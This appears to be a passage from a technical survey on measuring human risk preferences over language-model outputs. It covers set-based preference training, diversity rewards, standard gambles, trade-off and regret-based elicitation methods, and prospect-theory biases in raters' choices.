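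In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 40 people 20 outputs from each of two prompts and asked factual questions, such as which prompt more often led to a particular name. Answers were 10 percentage points more accurate with a plain list than with a graph that merged shared phrases. In a separate experiment, where people judged which of two sets was more varied, the graph was better by 12 points. Some participants complained that the list made them scroll and remember outputs from many lines earlier. Reif and colleagues also interviewed 13 researchers who work with language models. The interviewees often looked at five to ten outputs per prompt, yet they considered rare outliers disproportionately important for safety.

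Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, had four expert annotators compare groups of responses from an ordinary chat model and from a system that combines that model with the version from before its alignment training. The annotators found the combined system's responses more diverse on 79 percent of prompts from one dataset and 64 percent from another. They agreed with each other only modestly (Fleiss' kappa was 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers treat a group's quality as the average quality of its responses, so only the diversity question was about the group as a whole.

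Smaller studies asked similar questions. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), people saw four responses from each of two models on 18 prompts and scored which model was more diverse. Raters in *T-DIG* (2026) scored sets of four images for variation along a requested dimension and for how well they matched the prompt. *ImageReFL* (2025) comes closest to a choice between sets, because annotators also said which of two rows of images was more appealing. But judging how images look doesn't show how much risk of a harmful output someone would accept.

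### What a small set leaves out

A set drawn at random from G may not contain the harmful answer at all:

| Draws from G | No harmful answer | Exactly one | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 5 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| 10 | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| 20 | 12% | 27% | 61% |

Five draws from G can never show its true harm rate of one in ten. They usually make G look harmless, and otherwise make harm look at least twice as common as it is. A rater with u(B) = 0.95 who judges sets by their average value would prefer G's set only when it contains no harmful answer, which happens in 59 percent of comparisons with five draws per set and 35 percent with ten. A researcher who recorded each choice as a preference between policies would therefore wrongly find a majority for G with sets of five, but not with sets of ten.

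Wang, Zhao and colleagues use the same effect to explain why groups help when labels are unreliable. In one experiment they labelled every response from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as better than every response from an 8-billion-parameter one, which is true on average but not always. Training on groups of two or three worked better than training on single responses. When GPT-4o labelled the groups instead, the advantage largely disappeared. So part of the benefit of groups comes from correcting wrong labels, not from information about the groups as wholes.

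Recording what each set contained, instead of which policy produced it, avoids the wrong verdict. But 59 percent of the five-draw questions would then compare five excellent answers with five adequate ones. Everyone prefers the excellent answers, so these questions would provide no information about u(B). Rarer failures require more draws. If a policy fails 1 percent of the time, the chance that n draws include no failure is 0.99ⁿ, and it takes 299 draws to bring this below 5 percent. For a failure rate of one in a thousand, it takes 2,995.

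A researcher can remove this element of chance by matching the set's composition to the probabilities. Nine copies or variants of A and one of C represent G exactly. Nineteen excellent answers and one harmful one raise p to 0.95.

To compose a set, the researcher has to know the probabilities beforehand, which can require hundreds of draws and a reliable way to recognise failures. The researcher also has to decide which texts count as the same kind of answer, and the researchers Reif and colleagues interviewed had no agreed way to do this. Showing a failure rate of exactly 1 percent takes 100 outputs, five times as many as participants had to read per prompt in the list experiment. The outputs in a composed set are also not drawn independently, so the product of probabilities that mDPO relies on no longer describes how the set was produced.

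### A bundle or a random draw

Even a perfectly composed set represents a lottery only if the rater imagines that the user will receive one output at random. Some raters may instead imagine that the user receives the whole set. If the user can read all ten answers and follow the best, nine excellent answers and a harmful one are better than ten adequate ones. If the user might follow all ten, a rater may reject any set that contains a harmful answer. Neither preference depends on u(B), but a researcher who assumed a random draw would conclude from the first that u(B) is below 0.9 and from the second that it is above 0.9.

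Clear instructions can help, for example by telling raters that a computer will pick one of the ten answers at random and send only that one to the patient. Researchers can check whether raters understood this by changing the proportions. If G's set had nine harmful answers and one excellent one, a rater who imagines the user choosing the best answer would still pick it, but a rater who imagines a random draw would pick it only if u(B) were below 0.1.

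Users sometimes receive a whole bundle of outputs. An image generator may show four pictures at once, and some of the people Reif and colleagues interviewed wanted to offer writers a range of story ideas. The outcome is then the bundle, and a person who values variety within it can satisfy all the vNM axioms. But their utility is a function of bundles, and it need not be a sum or average of the values of the separate outputs. Measuring the curvature of that function would require lotteries over bundles.

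### Why curvature can't represent a taste for variety

Even when each user gets only one output, someone may still care about the mix of outputs the model produces. Wang, Zhao and colleagues point out that when a user asks for a random digit, there is no reason to prefer a 3 to a 5, but there is a reason to prefer a model that gives all ten digits equally often to one that always gives 7.

No utility on single digits can represent both attitudes. If all digits are equally good, they have the same utility c, and the expected utility of any policy π is

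$$\sum_{d=0}^{9}\pi(d)\,u(d)=c\sum_{d=0}^{9}\pi(d)=c$$

The even mixture and the policy that always gives 7 therefore have the same value. Applying a nonlinear transformation to these utilities doesn't separate them, because equal utilities stay equal under any transformation.

The result holds even if the digits have different utilities. The even mixture's expected utility is the average of the digits' utilities, so it can't exceed the utility of the best digit. Anyone who strictly prefers the mixture to each digit on its own has no vNM utility over digits, because their preferences violate independence. A preference for a balanced mix of images of doctors has the same structure when each user sees only one image.

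One could restore expected utility by describing the outcomes more finely, so that a 7 from a fair random generator counts as a different outcome from a 7 from a model that always outputs 7. But the utility of a 7 would then depend on the whole policy, so a reward model given only the prompt and the digit could not learn it.

Set comparisons can therefore reveal preferences that no curvature of a utility function can represent, provided that raters know the user will receive only one output. For example, if a rater picks a varied set of digits over ten copies of any single digit, no utility function over single digits can reproduce those choices, however many answers a researcher collects.

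### Whether averaged scores can capture it

The group score in mDPO is an average of scores for single outputs, so the same proof applies. With any fixed set of scores, a varied group can't score higher than a group of copies of its best member. The formula therefore can't represent a rater's preference for variety, although mDPO did make the models' outputs more varied.

It can do this because its scores are relative to the starting model. Suppose the starting model gives 7 with probability 0.55 and each of the other nine digits with probability 0.05. Moving to an even distribution requires scores of β log(0.1/0.55) = −1.70β for 7 and β log(0.1/0.05) = 0.69β for the others. These scores compensate for the model's tendency to give 7 too often, but they would also rank a 3 above a 7, although the user has no such preference.

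The compensation works only for this starting model and this penalty. If developers kept the scores as a reward but halved the penalty weight, the best policy would give 7 only 1 percent of the time and each other digit 11 percent of the time. Without any penalty, it would never give 7. Li and colleagues' method for images similarly reduces the comparison between sets to separate terms for each image, which make images from preferred sets more likely and images from rejected sets less likely.

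To represent the taste itself, the reward for an output has to depend on the other outputs. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, study a simple reward of this kind. Each output earns its own value f plus λ times the share of the other outputs in its group that differ from it. The average reward of a policy is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[f(y)]+\lambda\Big(1-\sum_y\pi(y)^2\Big)$$

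The second term is the chance that two draws differ. For digits, it is 0.9 if the model gives each digit with equal probability and 0 if it always gives 7. The term contains squared probabilities, so no score for single outputs can replace it.

Standard training can weaken or cancel this bonus. GRPO measures each output's reward against its group's average, so in a group of two, where both outputs earn the same bonus, the bonus cancels. Gao and colleagues prove that with K outputs per group, GRPO gives the bonus only (K − 2)/(2(K − 1)) of its correct weight, which is a third for groups of four and always less than half. Their alternative, Team-GRPO, credits each output with its effect on the whole group's reward. They used each method to train a 9-billion-parameter model to match the spread of human answers to opinion questions, with two samples per question. The squared error rose from 0.20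 to 0.49 with GRPO and fell to 0.08 with Team-GRPO.

More general methods could use a score based on people's choices between sets. *SPIRAL* (2026) describes set reinforcement learning, which gives a single reward to a set of independent draws. The training recipe in *Poly-EPO* (2026) works with any scoring function that ignores the order of the outputs, and it credits each output according to the scores of the sets that include it.

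A researcher could estimate λ in Gao and colleagues' simpler formula from a single point of indifference, much as a standard gamble is used to find u(B). Suppose one output is better than another by g, and a person is indifferent between a policy that always gives the better output and a policy that gives each output half the time. The second policy loses g/2 in average value and gains λ/2 from variety, so λ equals g. The formula then predicts that this person would prefer a policy that gives the better output three-quarters of the time, and the other output otherwise, to either of the first two policies. A further set comparison could test this prediction.

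## Designing the lottery questions

People's choices between gambles can determine u(B) only if the questions isolate it. Decision analysts have developed several question formats for this purpose, mostly for gambles over money or years of life, and researchers can adapt them to model outputs. Suppose answers to the medical question come in five grades: excellent, good, adequate, poor and harmful. In the earlier example, answer A is excellent, B is adequate and C is harmful.

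### The standard gamble

For a middling output, the question could read:

> One patient will ask this question. Would you rather the patient received (1) this adequate answer for certain, or (2) an answer drawn at random by a computer, which will be this excellent answer in 90 cases out of 100 and this harmful answer in the other 10?

If the rater picks the first option again, u(B) is at least 0.9. Instead of repeating the question with other probabilities, the researcher can ask for the probability at which the rater would switch. The researcher needs only three outputs, because the probability varies and not the text.

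The format tends to place middling outputs too high. *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (Wakker and Deneffe, 1996) discusses two causes. First, people overvalue a sure option compared with a risky one, which is part of a wider tendency to distort probabilities near 0 and 1. Second, when people have to name a probability, they pay more attention to the probabilities and dislike the gamble more. Yes/no questions may weaken the second effect, because the rater never names a probability.

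A researcher can also remove the certain option by mixing both options with the harmful answer. The rater then chooses between two gambles. The first gives the adequate answer or the harmful one with equal probability, and the second gives the excellent answer with probability q and the harmful one otherwise. The rater is indifferent when q = u(B)/2, so a rater with u(B) = 0.9 switches at q = 0.45. Wakker and Deneffe credit this format, called the lottery equivalent, to McCord and de Neufville, and note that it reduces but doesn't remove the effect of distorted probabilities.

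### The certainty equivalent

Here the gamble stays the same and the certain output changes:

> A computer will toss a fair coin and send the patient either this excellent answer or this harmful one. Here are ten other answers, ranked from worst to best. Which is the worst answer you would accept for certain instead of the coin toss?

If the rater accepts answer 6 but not answer 5 in place of a coin toss between the excellent and harmful answers, then answer 6 has a utility of at least 0.5 and answer 5 has a utility of at most 0.5. The rater can then compare other answers with a coin toss between answer 6 and the excellent answer to find one with a utility of about 0.75, and with a coin toss between answer 6 and the harmful answer to find one with a utility of about 0.25. Raters only have to think about 50% probabilities, but an error in the first choice carries over to the later utility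 estimates.

The format works best when outputs vary smoothly. If raters have only ten texts to choose from, there may be none they value about as much as a gamble over texts, whereas some sum of money always matches a gamble over money. Overvaluing certainty also biases the results, because raters accept a worse answer than they should and the researcher then assigns that answer too high a utility. Another problem arises with numerical outcomes, where Wakker and Deneffe found that 20 of 81 participants simply calculated the gamble's average. Raters are less likely to do this with texts because there are no amounts to average.

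### The difference question

A third format compares two improvements:

> A computer will toss a fair coin. Would you rather it sent (1) the excellent answer on heads and the poor answer on tails, or (2) the good answer on heads and the adequate answer on tails?

A rater who maximises expected utility picks the first option when

$$\tfrac12u(\text{excellent})+\tfrac12u(\text{poor})>\tfrac12u(\text{good})+\tfrac12u(\text{adequate})$$

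Doubling both sides and rearranging gives

$$u(\text{excellent})-u(\text{good})>u(\text{adequate})-u(\text{poor})$$

The choice therefore shows whether going from good to excellent is worth more than going from poor to adequate. Bowling and colleagues use the same kind of coin toss to compare differences between histories. A weighted coin again tests multiples. If heads comes up with probability 1/(1 + α), the rater picks the first option when the first improvement is worth more than α times the second. For example, a coin that lands heads one time in three tests whether the first improvement is worth more than twice the second.

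Neither option is certain, which removes one source of bias, but raters may still distort the probabilities. According to Wakker and Deneffe, the average person treats an even chance of the better outcome as less than even. A rater who gives it a weight of 0.45 will pick the first option only if the improvement from good to excellent is at least 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, times as large as the other improvement. The studies they cite suggest that people on average overweight probabilities below one third, underweight those above it and leave one third unchanged. The coin that lands heads one time in three would therefore avoid the average bias, but not the bias of an individual rater.

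### The trade-off method

Wakker and Deneffe designed their own method so that the weight cancels out. It requires two indifferences that share the same event and the same pair of reference outcomes. The database agent provides a suitable example, because the share of records it recovers can take any value:

> The fault is either in the disk or in the controller. Repair 1 recovers 40 percent of the records if the fault is in the disk and 20 percent if it is in the controller. Repair 2 recovers 10 percent if the fault is in the controller. What percentage of the records would repair 2 have to recover if the fault is in the disk for you to find the two repairs equally good?

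Suppose the answer is 50 percent. The researcher then asks the question again with 50 in place of 40, and the answer is 62. If w is the weight the rater gives to a disk fault, the two indifferences imply

$$w\,[u(50)-u(40)]=(1-w)\,[u(20)-u(10)]$$
$$w\,[u(62)-u(50)]=(1-w)\,[u(20)-u(10)]$$

The right-hand sides are identical, so u(62) − u(50) = u(50) − u(40), whatever w is. If further questions give 77 and 97, the values 40, 50, 62, 77 and 97 are equally spaced in utility. If we set the utility of recovering 40 percent to 0 and 97 percent to 1, recovering 62 percent has a utility of 0.5.

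The researcher doesn't need to know the probability of a disk fault, and the rater may distort it, as long as the rater gives it the same weight in every question. Wakker and Deneffe prove that the method remains valid under cumulative prospect theory, a leading model of how people distort probabilities. Under that theory, the reference outcomes, here 10 and 20 percent, must lie outside the range the researcher is measuring, and the outcomes must be either all gains or all losses.

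They tested the method on people with two sets of outcomes. In one experiment, participants imagined having one of two diseases and chose between operations that would give them different numbers of years to live. In the other, they chose between investments whose returns depended on an election. The trade-off questions divided each range into four equal steps of utility. Participants who maximised expected utility should then have had break-even probabilities of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 for the three points between the steps. Their actual averages were higher:

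| Utility from the trade-off method | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average break-even probability, years of life (20 people) | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Average break-even probability, money (35 people) | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.79 |

These differences are large enough to change which policy is better. When the trade-off method placed a number of years halfway up the scale, participants were on average indifferent between having those years for certain and taking a standard gamble with a 30 percent risk of the worst outcome. If the two methods agreed, that risk would have been 50 percent. Wakker and Deneffe conclude that participants valued additional years and money in similar ways but distorted probabilities more when their lives were at stake. If so, standard gambles over medical answers would make a model too cautious.

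The experiment shows that the methods give different utilities, but not that the trade-off utilities are correct. The trade-off questions always came first and gave no exact probabilities, while the standard gambles came last and gave exact ones. Some participants may also have used a shortcut, since 16 of the 81 gave answers that rose by the same amount each time.

The method has practical drawbacks too. It takes one more indifference judgment than a standard gamble to obtain the same number of utilities, and errors accumulate because each answer becomes part of the next question. If the errors are independent and equally large, the typical error in the ninth value is three times that in the first. The researcher also can't choose where the sequence ends. Four participants in the life experiment gave such high answers that no plausible lifespan could match the last gamble.

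For texts, a researcher could replace the uncertain event with a second prompt. Suppose one model writes the clumsy letter E and another writes the polished letter D. The researcher looks for a pair of medical answers, with the better one coming from the model that wrote E, that makes the two models equally good. The improvement between the two answers is then worth as much as the improvement from E to D. Repeating this from the better medical answer gives another step of equal value, and the researcher never has to state any probabilities. Wakker and Deneffe show that their method works even when the value of an outcome depends on the event, as it does here. But the researcher needs many medical answers to find close matches, and the value of the letter must not depend on the medical answer.

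### Calibrating a five-grade scale

Standard gambles are the simplest way to put numbers on a short scale of grades. The researcher gives the harmful grade a utility of 0 and the excellent grade a utility of 1, then estimates the utility of each middle grade by bisection. The rater first chooses between a middle-grade answer for certain and a gamble with equal chances of an excellent or a harmful answer. If the rater prefers the certain answer, its utility is between 0.5 and 1, and the next gamble raises the probability of the excellent answer to 0.75. If the rater prefers the gamble, the next probability is 0.25. Each choice halves the range, so seven choices narrow it to 1/128, or about 0.008.

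The table follows a rater who makes no mistakes and whose utilities are 0.70 for poor, 0.95 for adequate and 0.98 for good. Each cell gives the gamble's chance of an excellent answer and the option the rater picks:

| Question | Poor | Adequate | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50%, certain | 50%, certain | 50%, certain |
| 2 | 75%, gamble | 75%, certain | 75%, certain |
| 3 | 62.5%, certain | 87.5%, certain | 87.5%, certain |
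| 4 | 68.8%, certain | 93.8%, certain | 93.8%, certain |
| 5 | 71.9%, gamble | 96.9%, gamble | 96.9%, certain |
| 6 | 70.3%, gamble | 95.3%, gamble | 98.4%, gamble |
| 7 | 69.5%, certain | 94.5%, certain | 97.7%, certain |
| Utility | 0.695 to 0.703 | 0.945 to 0.953 | 0.977 to 0.984 |

The whole scale takes 21 answers, but using the order of the grades reduces this to 17. Once the researcher knows that adequate is above 0.945, the search for good can start there and needs only three questions. Bowling and colleagues use a similar search in an algorithm that constructs a reward function from preferences. The algorithm first sorts the outcomes and then finds each one's break-even point between the best and the worst.

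Using the calibrated utilities can change which model a developer chooses. Suppose model A gives 70 percent excellent, 28 percent adequate and 2 percent harmful answers, while model B gives 20 percent excellent, 60 percent good and 20 percent adequate answers. If the developer treats the grades as equally spaced, A averages 0.84 and B averages 0.75. With the calibrated utilities, A averages 0.966 and B averages 0.978, so B is better.

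Real raters make mistakes, and bisection can't recover from them. If this rater accidentally picked the gamble in the first question about the adequate grade, the search would end just below 0.5 even if every later answer were correct. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, cite evidence that people choose consistently in about 75 to 85 percent of risky choices. If a rater independently made a mistake on 10 percent of questions, repeated answers would agree 82 percent of the time, but all seven answers in a search would be correct only 48 percent of the time. A researcher would therefore need to repeat questions and fit a statistical model to the answers.

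### Linking the scales of two prompts

Letters need a scale of their own, which takes another 21 answers if they also have five grades. One further search, over policies that differ on both prompts, then gives the two scales a common unit:

> Version 1 of the model always gives the excellent medical answer but writes the clumsy letter. Version 2 writes the polished letter, but 5 in 100 of its medical answers are harmful and the rest are excellent. Which version would you release?

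If bisection shows that the developer is indifferent at 5 percent, the researcher multiplies every letter utility by 0.05. Measuring both scales and the link between them takes 49 answers.

After seven answers, the researcher knows only that this multiplier is between 0.047 and 0.055. Replacing the harmful answers in version 2 with poor ones gives a narrower range. Utility drops by 0.30 from excellent to poor, so the developer is now indifferent when about one medical answer in six is poor. After seven answers to this version, the multiplier is between 0.049 and 0.052, even allowing for uncertainty in the poor grade's utility. The question is also easier for the developer to answer, since one in six is easier to imagine than one in twenty.

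### Choosing the worst outcome

The choice of the worst outcome matters even more when some harms are extreme. Suppose the bottom grade is an answer that would kill the patient, and the rater would accept at most a one in a thousand chance of it to get an excellent answer instead of an adequate one. The adequate answer then has a utility of 0.999. If the gaps between the other grades keep their proportions, good is at 0.9996 and poor at 0.994. All three are in the top 1/128 of the scale, so the three searches would end in the same range and the researcher would learn nothing about how far apart the grades are. The probabilities in the questions would also be close to 1, where people distort them most.

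A milder anchor avoids this. With poor at 0 and excellent at 1, adequate is at 0.83 and good at 0.93, and bisection separates them easily. The researcher can then place the fatal answer with one further search, which compares an adequate answer for certain with a gamble that gives the fatal answer with probability q and an excellent one otherwise. At indifference,

$$u(\text{fatal})=1-\frac{1-u(\text{adequate})}{q}$$

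With q at 0.001, the fatal answer has a utility of about −166. If the rater had said 0.002, it would be about −82. A small error in judging a tiny probability can halve or double the weight of the worst harm, but it doesn't affect the ordinary grades. Repeatedly halving the range from 0 to 1 is also an inefficient way to find such a small q, so it is better to try one in ten, one in a hundred and one in a thousand first.

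Some people will refuse every gamble that could produce the fatal answer. Their preferences violate continuity, so no finite utility for that answer can represent them. A developer who shares this view can instead limit how often the model may give such answers and maximise the average utility of the rest. Bowling and colleagues show with a small example that goals with such a limit can violate both continuity and independence, so the developer gives up having a single reward whose average ranks all policies.

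### Asking only the questions that affect the decision

A developer choosing between the bold and the steady model doesn't need all 21 answers. Neither model ever gives a poor answer, so that grade's utility can't matter. The steady model's average minus the bold model's is

$$-0.5+0.6\,u(\text{good})-0.08\,u(\text{adequate})$$

which is positive whenever u(good) is above 0.967, no matter where adequate lies. The fifth question about the good grade already establishes this.

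Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, turned this idea into a general procedure. They start with an upper and a lower bound on each reward. The regret of a policy under a particular reward is the value it loses compared with the best policy for that reward. The procedure finds the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over the set R of rewards that fit the answers so far:

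$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{r\in R}\;\max_{\pi'}\;\big[V_r(\pi')-V_r(\pi)\big]$$

Here V_r(π) is the expected value of policy π under reward r. This number, the minimax regret, is also a guarantee: no other policy can be better by more than that amount, whatever the true reward. For the two models, questions about the good grade change the worst-case regrets as follows:

| Questions answered | Lower bound on u(good) | Regret of bold model | Regret of steady model |
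|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.10 | 0.045 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 0.10 | 0.013 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.10 | 0 |

A developer who would tolerate a loss of 0.05 could stop after three questions and choose the steady model.

Regan and Boutilier ask only whether a reward is at least some number b. They point out that this question, which few people could answer directly, can be posed as a standard gamble between the best and worst rewards. Their best rule for choosing the next question multiplies the gap between each reward's bounds by how often that reward occurs, either under the current minimax policy or under the rival policy that could beat it by the most. It then picks the reward with the largest product and sets b to the midpoint between its bounds. In the example, the first products are 0.6 for good, 0.28 for adequate and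 0 for poor. The rule would settle the choice in eight questions, including three unnecessary ones about the adequate grade.

Regan and Boutilier tested the procedure on 20 randomly generated problems with ten states and five actions each, which makes 50 unknown rewards per problem. It found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50. At the end, the bounds on the rewards still had 68 percent of their original total width. A rule that always halved the widest gap between bounds reduced the total width to 16 percent but was slower to find good policies. In a larger problem about allocating computer resources, with 900 combinations of state and action, regret was almost zero after 200 questions, which covered about 12 percent of the combinations.

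A program that never made mistakes answered all these questions. The procedure also needs to know how often each policy produces each outcome. For a language model, developers would have to estimate these frequencies from samples. The unanswered questions could become important if developers later trained a model that behaved differently.

Regan and Boutilier list other questions that would fit the same procedure, including direct comparisons of policies, full or partial trajectories, and distributions over trajectories. Comparing policies lets people judge long-term value without separating it from immediate reward, but Regan and Boutilier expect it to be mentally demanding. They suggest summaries that count how often important events would happen under each policy. For the database agent, a summary might be "out of 100 repairs, 90 restore everything and 10 destroy the records." People comparing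 two such summaries would be comparing two lotteries described in plain terms.

### Learning the attitude to risk as well

The methods so far assume that people maximise expected utility, or at least that any distortion cancels out. In *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023) try to learn the values of outcomes and the attitude to risk together. They start with a finite list of candidates, each of which combines a cost for every outcome with a rule for averaging costs. The rule may give extra weight to the worst outcomes, as CVaR does. They then choose the probabilities in each question so that the leading candidates predict different choices.

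Suppose one candidate has u(B) = 0.95 and uses the ordinary average over outcomes, while another has u(B) = 0.85 and averages only the worst half of outcomes. Both rank the safe policy S above the gamble G, so asking about S and G can't separate them. Mixing each policy half and half with one that always gives the excellent answer reverses the second candidate's ranking, as in the earlier CVaR example, but not the first's. The mixtures with S and G score 0.975 and 0.95 under the first candidate, and 0.85 and 0.90 under the second.

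Cheng and colleagues measure how well a question separates two candidates by multiplying two regrets: what the first candidate would lose by making the second one's choice, and the reverse. This product is 0 for the original question and 0.025 × 0.05 = 0.00125 for the new one. After each choice, they update the weight of every candidate:

$$\text{weight}\;\propto\;\exp\Big(-k\sum_{\text{choices}}\text{regret}\Big)$$

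If k is 50 and the rater picks the mixture with S, the second candidate's regret is 0.05, so the first candidate becomes about 12 (e^2.5) times as likely as the second. The next question separates the two candidates with the highest weights.

Even random questions provably identify the true candidate eventually, if it is on the list and the person always chooses consistently with it. In simulations, deliberately chosen questions did so much faster. At least three outcomes that differ in how bad they are are necessary, because with only two, everyone picks the option with the smaller chance of the worse outcome, whatever their attitude to risk.

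*A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liu and Wei, 2026) extends the approach to people who make mistakes. An answer can change the relative weight of two candidates only by a fixed factor, so no single mistake eliminates the true one. The algorithm also sometimes picks a random pair of candidates to separate, in case the leading pair is wrong. The paper proves that the weight of the true candidate approaches 1 exponentially fast, provided the person chooses correctly at some minimum rate above one half.

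However, the guaranteed rate is very slow. With 20 candidates, a random pair in one question out of ten, an 80 percent chance of a correct choice and a learning rate of 1, the exponent grows by only about 0.0003 per question. The theorem therefore shows that the method works in the long run, but it doesn't show that a short questionnaire is enough. Liu and colleagues also treat the value of each outcome as known, since their example questions concern financial losses, whereas for model outputs those values are the main unknown.

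*Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) deals with unknown probability weights and unknown utilities under cumulative prospect theory. The value of a gamble contains products of the two, which are difficult to handle. The paper's questions avoid these products, so that each answer compares the weight of one probability with the utility of one outcome. A standard gamble has this form too. If the rater picks the adequate answer over a 90 percent chance of the excellent one, the adequate answer's utility, u(B), is above the weight they give to 90 percent. That weight may be well below 0.9. To separate utilities from weights, Wakker and Deneffe suggest measuring the utilities first with trade-off questions, then using them to work out the weights.

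Other recent methods keep expected utility and focus on choosing questions efficiently. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) compares a gamble over two amounts with a third amount for certain, and each answer narrows the set of possible utility functions. *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (2026) chooses pairs of lotteries to split this set, and warns that asking too many questions may make the answers worse. It assumes that utility rises at a decreasing rate, as do Chen and Liu. This assumption helps with money, where one can say that the second thousand dollars adds less than the first. Grades of text have an order but no amounts, so a researcher can use the order to rule out some utilities but cannot assume such a curve.

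## Presenting lotteries so that people can judge them

A standard gamble measures u(B) correctly only if raters treat a 10 percent chance as 10 percent and don't give an output extra credit for being guaranteed. Decades of experiments, mostly about money, show that people often violate both conditions. Their choices also depend on how the researcher displays the odds.

### Allais's problem and the certainty effect

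The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known counterexample to the independence axiom in 1953. It consists of two choices, restated here with the three medical answers:

| | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | B for certain | A 10%, B 89%, C 1% |
| Choice 2 | B 11%, C 89% | A 10%, C 90% |

Allais's outcomes were 500 million francs (A), 100 million (B) and nothing (C). Many people take the certain 100 million in the first choice and the 10 percent chance of 500 million in the second. Set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. The first answer implies u(B) > 0.1 + 0.89u(B), so u(B) must be above 0.909. The second implies 0.1 > 0.11u(B), so u(B) must be below 0.909, and no utility scale fits both answers.

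The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested a version with smaller sums in *Prospect Theory* (1979). Of 72 people, 82 percent preferred a guaranteed 2,400 Israeli pounds to a gamble with a 33 percent chance of 2,500, a 66 percent chance of 2,400 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. But 83 percent preferred a 33 percent chance of 2,500 to a 34 percent chance of 2,400. Kahneman and Tversky called the extra attraction of sure outcomes the certainty effect.

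Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, found the same effect with a simpler pair of questions. In their main experiment, 999 people chose between a bag of coloured tickets that paid a fixed sum for certain and one that paid $30 with probability p. The fixed sum was a dollar above the gamble's average payout in half the questions and a dollar below it in the rest, so someone who cared only about averages would have chosen the fixed sum 50 percent of the time. People who described both options in a table before choosing took the fixed sum 74 percent of the time. The researchers then cut every chance of winning to a fifth of its original value, so that neither option was certain. By independence, this should not affect people's choices, but they picked the safer option 15 percentage points less often.

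The drop was largest when p was high and almost absent when p was low. Questions about harmful outputs usually need a high p, because few people would accept a large risk of harm. A researcher who offers the adequate answer for certain will therefore tend to get a higher u(B) than one who mixes both options with the harmful answer.

### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky explained such choices with a theory that changes expected utility in two ways. People weight outcomes by a distorted version of their probabilities, and they value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually the status quo. In the version that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, the value of gaining or losing an amount x is

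$$v(x)=\begin{cases}x^{\alpha} & x\ge 0\\ -\lambda(-x)^{\beta} & x<0\end{cases}$$

and the weight of a probability p is

$$w^{+}(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\big(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}$$

for gains. The weight for losses, w⁻, has the same form with δ in place of γ. A gamble with one gain and one loss is worth the weighted sum of their values. With several gains or several losses, the weights apply to cumulative probabilities, such as the chance of winning at least a given amount.

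Tversky and Kahneman estimated these parameters from the choices of 25 graduate students. The median estimates were 0.88 for α and β, 2.25 for λ, 0.61 for γ and 0.69 for δ. Because λ is above 1, a loss counts more than twice as much as an equal gain, which is known as loss aversion. The other two parameters give these weights:

| Stated probability | Weight for a gain | Weight for a loss |
|---|---|---|
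| 1% | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| 90% | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| 99% | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Texts have no amounts, so the powers α and β don't apply to them, but the probability weights and loss aversion might. Consider a rater with u(B) = 0.8, for whom the gamble G (a 90 percent chance of the excellent answer, otherwise the harmful one) is better than the safe policy S. If the rater sees all three answers as gains and weights probabilities as the formula predicts, G is worth only 0.71, so the rater picks S. They would switch to G only if the chance of the excellent answer were at least about 0.95. A researcher who assumes expected utility would therefore record u(B) as 0.95 and train a more cautious model than the rater wants.

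Loss aversion adds to this if the rater treats the adequate answer as the reference point. The excellent answer is then a gain of 1 − u(B) and the harmful one a loss of u(B), so the rater takes the gamble when

$$w^{+}(p)\,[1-u(B)]>\lambda\,w^{-}(1-p)\,u(B)$$

With u(B) = 0.8, the switch comes at about 0.96.

Health researchers have long dealt with this bias, because they use standard gambles to value states of illness. A patient might choose between living with chronic pain for certain and having an operation that will either cure the pain or kill them. Standard gambles usually give higher utilities than time trade-offs, in which people say how many years in full health would be as good as, say, ten years in pain. Han Bleichrodt argued in 2002 that probability weighting, loss aversion and people's focus on the probability they are asked to name together raise standard-gamble utilities. He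 also argued that the biases in time trade-offs partly cancel out.

For an outcome halfway up the scale, the 1992 estimates predict a break-even probability of 0.65 without loss aversion and 0.79 with it. Participants in Wakker and Deneffe's experiment on years of life averaged 0.70. The agreement is only rough, since the estimates come from gambles over money and individuals differ widely.

### Inconsistent answers

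The consistency rates that Chen and Liu cite show that people also contradict themselves when they answer the same question twice. They do so more often on some questions than on others. *A Note on “When Are Decisions Improvable?”* (Enke and Graeber, 2026) analysed 948 choices between a sure payment and a gamble, each of which participants faced five times in a row. The share of people who changed their answer at least once rose with the variance of the gamble (r = 0.53) and was higher for middling probabilities than for extreme ones.

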